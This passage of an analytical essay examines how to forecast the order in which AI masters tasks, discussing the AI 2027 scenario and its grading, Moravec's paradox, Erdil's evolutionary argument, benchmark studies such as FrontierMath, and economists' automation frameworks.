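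If the premise holds, the brain shows that a task is physically possible for a computer, but not that known methods can achieve it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), who believes that human-like AI is possible in principle, gives the example of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. Biologists had known its complete wiring, all 302 neurons and 7,000 connections, for about thirty years, but a project to simulate the worm was still less than halfway there. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons. Children are another example. By Pinker's estimate, GPT-3 learned from the equivalent of 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child gets pretty good at language in three years. This proves that language can be learned from far less data, but engineers can't work out the method just by observing a child.

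The human brain shows that a physical system can prove theorems, fold laundry and sell software, but because people do all three with the same organ, it can't tell us which AI will master first. It also can't guide forecasts about tasks that people can't do. Nobody can look at a protein's chemical sequence and see the shape it will fold into, yet by 2020 an AI system could predict many of these shapes accurately. The brain doesn't set an upper limit on ability either. Aaronson notes that the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the brain's size, and that evolution never selected anyone for skill at algebraic number theory.

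### Limits that people imagined

People can imagine an AI lacking an ability as easily as they can imagine it having a new one, so we should expect famous mistakes of both kinds. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, because the best chess seemed to draw on the whole mind. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might announce that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter's mistake was to expect general intelligence to arrive no later than the best chess. By 2022, according to Aaronson, he was terrified of how powerful systems like GPT-3 would become.

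In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people cope with the world through bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody can write this knowledge down as rules. He had remarked in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. His target was the programming of his day, in which people wrote the rules by hand, and his argument has held up rather well as a claim about what those methods could reach. The systems that now translate and converse learned from examples instead. If his argument is read as a limit on all machines, then chess, and by now translation and conversation, count against it.

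In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said language models would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would not learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering the question correctly, and current models do so routinely. Either some text does explain it, or the models inferred it from related descriptions. LeCun's broader view, that text is a poor way to learn physics, could still be right. A model can answer a question about a table correctly in words and still misjudge images, as GPT-6 Astra does when it counts objects in pictures.

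Pinker made a smaller error of the same kind in June 2022. He observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, and said this was because the program was not set up to handle intentions. ChatGPT came out five months later, and people began using it for all three. Like Hofstadter and LeCun, Pinker could not see how a machine would do the task without something humans have, so he concluded that the machine needed it too.

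### Capabilities that people imagined

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast in the late 1950s that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. They based this on their program Logic Theorist, which had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of a famous logic textbook, and they expected the same kind of guided search to go much further. Chess took 40 years instead of ten, with Kasparov losing to a computer in 1997. A year earlier, a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that theorem counts as important, Simon and Newell were right to expect the two achievements at about the same time, but their date was some thirty years too early.

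In 1965 Simon made a much broader forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. That was false in 1985 and is still false in 2026, when robots have not yet been shown to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee. Simon also didn't predict which tasks machines would master first, because he gave the same date for all of them.

Forecasts about driverless cars show how a real prototype can mislead. Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, recalls hearing in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. When he wrote in 2025, he counted about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities that had them. In 2022 Pinker thought AI was still years, if not decades, from surpassing human drivers, while Aaronson thought Waymo's cars were already very nearly as safe as human drivers, at least as taxis in a city with detailed maps. The crash studies of 2026 support Aaronson's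 narrower claim, and he also guessed correctly that regulators would delay the cars. But nobody has yet met the 2012 promise of driverless cars for everyone.

More recent forecasters have made the same kind of mistake. *2025 in AI predictions* collects and grades claims about that year. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and none did. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by then, without specifying at which tasks. The collection rates his claim "mostly false", but notes that it is hard to judge because AI's abilities are so uneven.

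These cases show that people err in both directions, but not how often, because we remember the colourful failures. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed.

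### Brooks on magic

Brooks explains why such arguments are so hard to settle by imagining that a time traveller shows Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton sees it play music, take photographs and display the pages of his own book. He knows nothing of electricity, so he can't explain any of this or tell what else the device can do. He might ask whether it can turn lead into gold, since he has seen it make light without fire. He doesn't know about charging, so he might well assume that it will work forever, like a prism. And it might not occur to him that he could use it to talk to someone on the other side of the world.

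Brooks borrows from the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. If a technology is far enough from anything we understand, we don't know its limits, so no observation can count against a claim about it. When Brooks doubts that future AI will be dangerous, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and he replies, fairly, that this is not an argument.

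His warning applies to doubters too. Newton would have been just as unwise to say that the iPhone could not reach the other side of the world. Brooks himself tried to judge how far AI had to go by looking at existing programs, and wrote in 2017 that none could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That may have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to future progress. According to the graders, AI met the survey milestone for simple Python programs four years later.

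A resemblance to fiction doesn't refute a forecast either. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, points out that H. G. Wells described an atomic bomb in a 1914 novel, though his burned for days instead of exploding all at once. If President Roosevelt had dismissed Einstein's 1939 letter about such bombs as something out of Wells, he would have been mistaken. The page concludes that fiction is evidence neither for nor against a technology, which agrees with the argument from imagination. It also predicts that machines or living things will eventually put most of the matter in the universe to some use. Even if that is true, it doesn't help predict whether AI will master surgery before plumbing.

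### Is *AI 2027* a work of fiction?

The best-known recent forecast in story form is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is the essayist who graded the expert surveys. *AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, through five AI systems. Agent-1 is good at many things and great at helping with AI research. Agent-4, in September 2027, is better at that research than any human, and Agent-5, in 2028, surpasses the best people in every field. In the story, AI masters programming first, then AI research, then everything else. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year, although their median dates were later.

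Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions about AI into four types: dated outcomes, scenarios, plans, and statements about the problems or the field as a whole. A scenario, as they define it, is a claim that certain results will follow if certain conditions hold. *AI 2027* is partly a scenario in this sense and partly a long series of dated outcomes, so readers can fairly judge it as both.

Marcus calls the scenario a work of fiction dressed up as science. In one argument, he multiplies the probabilities of the unlikely things that the story needs to happen. If there are eight, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. Nearly all of this improbability comes from assuming independence. In the scenario, each system helps to build the next, so an early success makes later ones more likely. If the first step had a 5% chance and each of the other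 seven had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all eight would be 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or 1 in 2,560, which is ten million times higher. Both sets of numbers are invented. Any story with enough detail has a tiny chance of coming true exactly, including one in which AI progress stalls.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, accepts that last point. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine.

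Marcus is more persuasive when he asks how OpenBrain builds its machines. Agent-2 improves because its copies in data centres constantly produce artificial training data. Marcus agrees that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody knows how to produce reliable artificial data about the course of a drone war between India and Pakistan, or the effect of a 30% tariff on the world economy. Agent-3 depends on breakthroughs in memory and in a private machine language, and AI 2027 does not explain how anyone achieves them. In terms of the four claims, AI 2027 describes something conceivable and perhaps physically possible, but Marcus objects that it does not show that known methods can achieve it.

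### Grading the scenario

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) replies by checking the AI 2027 story against events. It gives the actual speed of progress on each measure as a percentage of the predicted speed. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 the project put the figure nearer 75%.

The individual results vary widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the authors expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace predicted by the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. The overall score also depends on the averaging method. The authors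 averaged by category. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

One of the measures, "uplift" (how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research), was estimated rather than observed. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that they compared their best guess for February 2026 with their April 2025 estimate. They had since decided that AI was less helpful in early 2025 than they first thought, so the low grade is mostly due to that revision.

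The authors found that AI was helping a lot with programming and less with other parts of AI research, which fits the story's order so far. But the predictions for 2025 were the easy ones, because most of them extended existing trends or products, and the steps that Marcus doubts come later. The authors' method also assumes that the order is right, because they respond to a gap between forecast and reality by running the same story faster or slower.

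Since then the evidence has moved sharply in their favour. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) drew on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR put progress at the AI developer Anthropic at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI is accelerating progress five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. But the estimate is very uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

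The authors' forecasts have swung widely. In January 2026, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, they expected AI to take over programming entirely in the early 2030s. By November they all thought that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed it down. They deserve credit for publishing these changes, but readers should not put much weight on any one version.

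Kokotajlo's earlier record is some evidence that writing scenarios can work. In 2021 he described the next five years of AI in a blog post, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that he got nearly everything right. Astral Codex Ten is Alexander's blog, so the praise comes from a co-author. Kokotajlo's misses included expecting AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a negotiation board game, in 2025 (it did so in 2022) and expecting a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come.

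### Experiments on technologies that don't exist

Researchers can also make speculation more scientific by running experiments on it. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, published in *Nature*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose that researchers simulate a future technology, randomly assign people to different versions of it and measure what they do. In their Moral Machine experiment, they asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare when it can't avoid a crash, and collected more than 40 million decisions. In other studies, people took orders from a robot boss whose decisions came from a hidden human operator.

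Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge three problems with asking people how they would react to a future technology. People are bad at predicting their own feelings, even in familiar situations. Society may change, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made care robots more acceptable. The technology may also turn out differently. Twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about improving their minds with nanotechnology, which has not developed in that direction. Rahwan's team therefore advises sticking to moderate changes and to technologies that have at least a small prototype (level 4 of 9 on NASA's readiness scale).

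These experiments can't show which capability comes next, because the experimenters choose the capability and then study how people react to it. An experiment with a robot boss, for example, doesn't show whether robots will manage offices before they clean them. The readiness scale is more useful to a forecaster, because a prototype is evidence that known methods can do at least part of the task, but a prototype doesn't show how long the rest will take. By the paper's own ratings, driverless cars were at level 6 in 2007 and at level 7 or 8 by 2015, and they reached the top of the scale only in 2024, with Waymo's service in San Francisco.

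### Making a scenario testable

Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as a claim that constrains what we expect, so a claim compatible with every outcome isn't a prediction. They suggest extracting the part of a grand claim that events could contradict, which is often much smaller. For example, Bruce Edmonds used a mathematical theorem to argue that no intelligence can do better than average in every circumstance. The theorem covers every circumstance that mathematics allows, so it limits AI very little. A machine could still beat people in every situation a person will ever meet.

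A forecaster has to choose words precise enough that strangers would agree on whether the forecast came true. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic of Kokotajlo's scenario forecasts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will not be "meaningfully self-improving". If METR is right that AI already causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic, readers will disagree about whether that counts as meaningful self-improvement.

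Some of the AI 2027 team's forecasts are also hard to check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human programmers to do so. The definition is clear, but it depends on a choice that no company is likely to face. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that graders can look up revenue and test scores, but nobody can yet measure whether a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended.

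Forecasting the order directly also helps, because a claim that AI will do A before B can be checked as soon as AI does either one. Coey, for example, guesses that AI will master Einstein's physics before software sales. To test the physics, researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1905 and ask physicists to judge whether it derives special relativity without hints. To test the sales, a company could give an AI system and its best salesperson similar lists of customers for a year and compare the revenue from each, minus what each cost. If AI passed the sales test first, Coey's guess would be wrong.

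## Are the tasks people find hard the ones machines find easy?

Forecasters who want a firmer basis than imagination often turn to Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. If this pattern held for all tasks, anyone could predict the order in which AI would master them by ranking them from hardest to easiest for people, and scientific research would come before folding clothes.

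Moravec argued that evolution explains this, because the parts of the brain that handle sight and movement hold the results of a billion years of experience, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how much work it takes. Reasoning seems hard to them because they are still bad at it, not because it is intrinsically difficult. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made the point more briefly with "easy things are hard", a remark quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

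Many people now take Moravec's paradox to mean that the harder a task is for humans, the easier it is for machines, so a forecaster can reverse a human difficulty ranking to get the machine one. The online essay *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the weaker claim that human and machine difficulty are hardly related, so a human ranking is useless even when reversed. The popular reading implies a rank correlation well below 0, and the essay's claim implies one near 0.

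### Erdil's version of the argument

A skill's evolutionary age alone doesn't make it hard for machines to copy. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore rebuilt Moravec's argument around what evolution could have stored in the brain.

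The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each connection stores one byte, the brain holds 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, and storing each of its 3 billion letters in two bits would take 750. Either size is less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's 100 terabytes, so genes can't contain what an adult knows. They can specify the brain's layout, how it learns and some instincts, but a person has to learn the rest. Evolution is more like designing a neural network and its training method than like training the network.

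Erdil then compares the brain's resources with those of AI systems. By his estimate, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ in the first 30 years of life, which last about a billion seconds. Leading AI systems use at least as much computation and far more data. If they also learned as efficiently as the brain, they would already be superhuman, so the brain must have better methods. Its methods can't be better for every task, though, because many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them.

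Erdil expects the brain's methods to be best for skills that are old and greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the animals around it are bad at it. The reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too new. Erdil concludes that AI will master a task early if evolution has done little to refine the human skill and developers can supply far more training data than a person sees in a lifetime.

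This argument assumes that evolution kept finding improvements when it had more time, instead of reaching the best design early. Erdil admits he can't prove this. He cites AI's poor performance on some tasks as evidence for it, but that is partly circular, because the argument is supposed to explain that performance.

### The gap between typical and best

Nobody can directly measure how much natural selection has refined a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at the gap between the median and the best performers among people who have trained for the same time. He expects strong selection to leave little variation. For example, nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. A wide gap is therefore a sign that AI will master the task early.

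The same idea explains why the paradox surprises people. They judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed everyone else, so they think chess is harder than language, and language harder than controlling their muscles. Erdil thinks the real order is the reverse.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives a reason to doubt that variation in people's ability is such a good guide to how hard the ability was to build. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 essay on Scott Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, quotes her argument that each generation brings new harmful mutations, so people will differ in an ability however hard it was to build. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design.

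Driving is also a difficult case for Erdil. It depends on recognising objects and moving between them, which animals have done for hundreds of millions of years, so Erdil's evolutionary argument implies that AI will master it late. But Alexander observed that the self-driving cars of 2017 seemed better than the worst human drivers and worse than the best, which suggests that people vary widely even at this task. Such wide variation would imply that AI will master driving early.

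### Erdil's predictions, two years on

Erdil applied his criteria to several kinds of work. He was predicting which would be partly or fully automated before others, not when.

| Work | Human skill | Training data | Gap between median and best | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in mathematics and science | new | scarce | large | early |
| Software engineering | new | abundant | substantial | early |
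| Novels, music and digital art | no older than language | abundant | large | early |
| Senior management | very new | scarce | very large | early in part |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | relies on old skills of eye and hand | not discussed | not discussed | late |

The best evidence comes from mathematics. To write the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, mathematicians spent weeks on a question from their own research and turned the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI had written on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

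GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31% by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. Epoch AI then used two models to look for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to review them. In June it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If the recorded answers to all 19 were wrong, a perfect solver could have scored only 62% on the original set, so some of the later rise comes from repairing the test. But scores had already risen from 5% to 38% before the repair, and they also rose on the repaired set. GPT-5.5 solved about 75% of it, as The Decoder reports in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%.

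OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen some of the problems, which might have helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no sign that it did. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it didn't. But Epoch AI ran this check on an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra.

AI has had less success with problems that no person has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, far below the 97.6% cited above. OpenAI had announced in August 2026 that the model had solved ten major open problems, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten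 Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that they had tried other major problems without success. Because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list in advance, their results include the failures as well.

Erdil still did better on mathematics than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, who in 2023 put proving theorems and solving open problems among the last tasks AI would master. It helped that models that reason before answering had begun to improve quickly at mathematics by the time he wrote. His explanation may also be wrong, even though his prediction was right. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes the progress partly to a cause unrelated to human evolution, which is that mathematical answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes.

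AI also made early progress in software engineering, as the 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified showed. Programming gives some support to Erdil's emphasis on data. Evolution prepared people no better for Python than for the obscure languages in EsoLang-Bench, so the amount of training data probably explains much of the gap between models' scores in Python and in those languages.

Art and management are harder to score because neither has a set of correct answers. AI now produces huge numbers of songs, pictures and stories, but Erdil didn't say how good they had to be. The AI Impacts surveys did set a standard, writing a best-selling novel, which AI had not met when Alexander graded the milestones. For management, Erdil expected AI to make executives much more productive while people kept the jobs for social and legal reasons. That forecast would fit a company whether its chief executive merely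 consults a chatbot or lets AI make nearly every decision. Testing it would require comparing the results of companies run with and without AI advice.

Erdil has been right so far about the jobs at the other end of the table. No robot does the whole job of a plumber, a surgeon or a car mechanic. But he also expected any job with high demands on perception and movement to be hard to automate, and Waymo's driverless taxis have been in service since 2020. If driving in certain cities and conditions counts as mastery, AI mastered a task of perception and movement several years before research-level mathematics.

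### Tasks that nobody talks about

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the tasks people find hard tend to be easy for AI, and vice versa. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, on the site AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested this claim, which is known as Moravec's paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, with a measure of how hard each one is for people and for AI. He says that people who believe the paradox are thinking only of tasks that AI researchers find interesting.

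| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | judging how bright an image is; noughts and crosses | playing football |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web | predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and AI, and these attract little attention. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, because they make almost no progress on them. They concentrate on the two groups in which people and AI differ. Tasks like playing football are easy for people but hard for AI, and researchers know they are possible because people do them. Tasks like web search are hard for people but easy for AI, and automating them makes people much more productive.

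A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks in each group. AI then finds half of the tasks hard whether people find them easy or hard, so the correlation is 0. Now suppose researchers discuss all 200 tasks on which people and AI differ, but only 10 from each of the two groups on which they agree. When half the tasks are hard for people and half are hard for AI, the correlation is simply the share of tasks on which they agree minus the share on which they differ:

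20/220 − 200/220 = −0.82.

A strong paradox has appeared even though tasks differ in difficulty for people and AI no more often than they would by chance. If researchers discussed 50 tasks instead of 10 from each of the two agreeing groups (hard for both and easy for both), the correlation between human and AI difficulty would be −0.33.

Selecting which tasks to discuss can even reverse a real correlation. Suppose that, of 400 tasks, 150 are easy for both people and AI, 150 are hard for both, 50 are easy only for people, and 50 are easy only for AI. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is then 0.5. If researchers discuss all 100 tasks that are easy for only one of the two, but only a tenth of each of the other groups, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.54.

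These numbers don't prove that the true correlation is 0, but they do mean that a forecaster can't infer it from a list of striking examples. Considering only interesting tasks doesn't solve the problem, because a task is interesting partly because people already know how AI does on it. In July 2025, research-level mathematics and predicting stock prices were both hard for people and for AI. Fourteen months later, AI could solve FrontierMath Tier 4 but, as far as anyone knows, still could not predict stock prices. Both tasks were hard for people throughout, so a forecaster could not have used human difficulty to predict which one would become easier for AI.

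### Is reasoning a separate skill?

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec wrote that reasoning was easy for computers, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well in closed worlds like chess, where people can write down all the rules, and badly in open-ended fields like law, where reasoning needs common sense. But common sense is supposed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Perhaps human reasoning uses older skills rather than forming a thin layer on top of them, in which case nobody can build it separately.

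If so, this also undermines Erdil's argument that AI will master reasoning early because evolution has had little time to improve it in people. If people reason with the same machinery they use to see and move, their reasoning benefits from hundreds of millions of years of improvement.

The results in mathematics count partly against Narayanan, who wrote in January 2026 that superhuman AI reasoning was a myth. FrontierMath's problems have fixed answers, so he could group them with chess. The open problems are harder to group with chess because no one knew the answers beforehand, but a computer can still check a proof. No one can check a legal argument that way, so the mathematical results don't weaken his doubts about law.

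Narayanan's argument from the history of computer vision is stronger. Vision used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines, but around 2012 neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind these networks in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but lacked suitable hardware. Anyone who relied on Moravec's paradox in 2011 would have expected vision to stay hard for machines. Narayanan thinks people now take the same false comfort about robots, since a breakthrough there could come just as suddenly.

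### Measuring both kinds of difficulty

Researchers have now measured how hard the same questions are for people and for machines, though only for small sets of tasks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 language models on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions, and estimated the percentage of people who would fail each question. In nearly every case, the models did worse on the questions that were harder for people, the opposite of the popular paradox.

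But the models still got some of the easiest questions wrong. Some could add 50-digit numbers but fail at 3,913 + 92. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used better data on how hard people find each problem. It took 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, for which the authorities publish the percentage of students who got each one wrong. Problems that were harder for students tended to be harder for models too, but student error rates explained only 27% of the variation in the models' accuracy when the models had to answer at once, and 18% when they could reason first. Models with nearly the same overall score could also miss different problems. One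 mostly missed problems that students found hard, while another solved the hardest ones and missed some that students found easy.

Comparisons across different kinds of task look more like Moravec's paradox. Experimental economists study effort by paying volunteers to do tedious tasks. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 20 attempts per task. Every model added three numbers correctly every time, but on average the models correctly counted the zeros in a table of 150 ones and zeros only 27.2% of the time. Economists have traditionally regarded the addition task as more demanding for people than the counting task.

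The other tasks don't all fit. The models scored 25% on small Sudoku puzzles, which most people don't find easy either. The best models also did much better than average. One counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time, and another solved 85% of the Sudokus. Belotti's team marked an answer wrong if the model needed more than about 2,000 words or pieces of words to reach it, including its reasoning. With a higher limit, some models might have done better on the slow tasks.

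Perception was also an exception in *CogToM* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what other people think, feel or see. On most of its tests, models did well where human experts agreed with one another and badly where they didn't. But on some, experts agreed more than 90% of the time while models scored between 30% and 80% on average, and tests of what a person can perceive were among the worst of these. *CogToM* calls this a case of Moravec's paradox.

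One experiment found both patterns. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave people and three leading models 100 puzzles, 20 of each of five kinds, such as mazes, Sudokus and arithmetic. The people and the models could all solve most of them, so the researchers measured effort instead of errors. They recorded how long people took and how much text the models wrote while reasoning.

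In Wang and colleagues' study of 100 puzzles, the puzzles of each kind that were harder for people were usually harder for models too. The average correlation within a kind was between 0.59 and 0.72, depending on the model, about as high as the correlation between one model and another. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, because the kinds of puzzle that were hardest for people were not the hardest for models. Arithmetic puzzles took people the longest but needed the least reasoning from models. Mazes needed the most reasoning from models but took people less time than average.

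A commenter on *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* suggested that difficulty may have a separate scale for each kind of work, such as recognising objects or manipulating symbols. The order of difficulty on each scale could be almost the same for people and machines, even if they were good at very different parts of it.

Five kinds of puzzle are too few to settle the question, and the time a person takes isn't equivalent to the length of a model's reasoning. Still, the result helps forecasters distinguish comparisons within one kind of task from comparisons between kinds. Within one kind, the items that are harder for people will probably be harder for AI too. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers and 38% of those in Tier 4, and unsolved problems were far harder for GPT-6 Astra than solved ones. But most arguments about the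 order in which AI will gain capabilities compare different kinds of task, where human difficulty is a poor guide and may predict the wrong order.

Forecasters can't rely on a model to estimate how hard people will find a task. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates with real exam results and found that the estimates agreed more with one another than with the results, and that larger models weren't reliably more accurate.

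### Adapting instead of predicting

Narayanan concludes that societies should stop trying to predict breakthroughs and get better at adapting to technology that is clearly on its way. He thinks they have time, because even important inventions spread slowly. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and there was little reason to doubt that driverless cars would eventually work. Governments could have spent those years deciding how to compensate drivers who would lose their jobs, but some are now trying to ban cars already on the road.

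His advice suits driving, because a driverless car affects few people until a company has built thousands of them and obtained permission to run them. But it is bad advice for some other capabilities. If a model could break into the computers that control a power grid, a single malicious user could cause damage within days of its release. The same is true of a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses protects nobody in these cases, so people need to prepare before the capability exists.

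Narayanan could answer that much of this preparation doesn't depend on a forecast. Power companies should repair their software and practise restoring the supply whether AI masters hacking next year or in ten years. But a government with a limited budget may have to choose whether to spend first on protecting power grids or, say, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and for that it needs some view of which AI capability will come first.

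## Can a list of task features say what AI will do next?

Economists wanted this kind of forecast long before language models existed, because they needed to know which workers computers could replace. Most of them used a list of task features. They predicted that machines would soon do tasks with the right features, such as clear rules or plenty of past examples, and that people would keep the rest. Such a list is useful for forecasting because anyone can apply it to tasks that no one has tried to automate. However, the features may describe what machines could do at the time rather than the tasks themselves.

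### What economists listed

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) divided work into nonroutine tasks and routine ones, such as adding up figures or sorting parts, which a worker can do by following explicit rules. They argued that computers would replace people at routine tasks and help them with nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication. Programmers at the time had to spell out every step, so they couldn't automate a skill that no one could put into words. The paper's examples of nonroutine work included medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and driving a truck.

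The rule fit the late twentieth century well. Autor and colleagues found that industries that adopted computers needed relatively less routine work and more nonroutine thinking. These shifts explained 30 to 40% of the rise in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. The rule did worse once machines could learn from examples. Machines now translate conversations and drive through San Francisco, though nobody has written down complete rules for either task.

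In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne named three bottlenecks to automation, all abilities that machines lacked: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. To measure them, they took nine features from a US government database of occupations, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and persuasion. They and other researchers judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, and a statistical model extended the judgments to 702. Their famous estimate was that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

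Frey and Osborne also predicted the order in which jobs would be automated. Transport, office and factory jobs would come first, then engineers would make progress on perception and manipulation, and creative and social work would take longest to automate. The last two steps now look reversed. AI writes stories and persuades strangers better than professionals do, while nobody has shown a robot folding laundry as fast as a shop employee.

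In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* showing what AI could do. Each row paired an input with an output. For example, the input might be a photograph and the output whether it contains a face, or the input a loan application and the output whether the applicant will repay. His rule of thumb was that AI could soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. The rule suited supervised learning, then the dominant method, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. But it can't be used to predict which longer tasks AI will master first.

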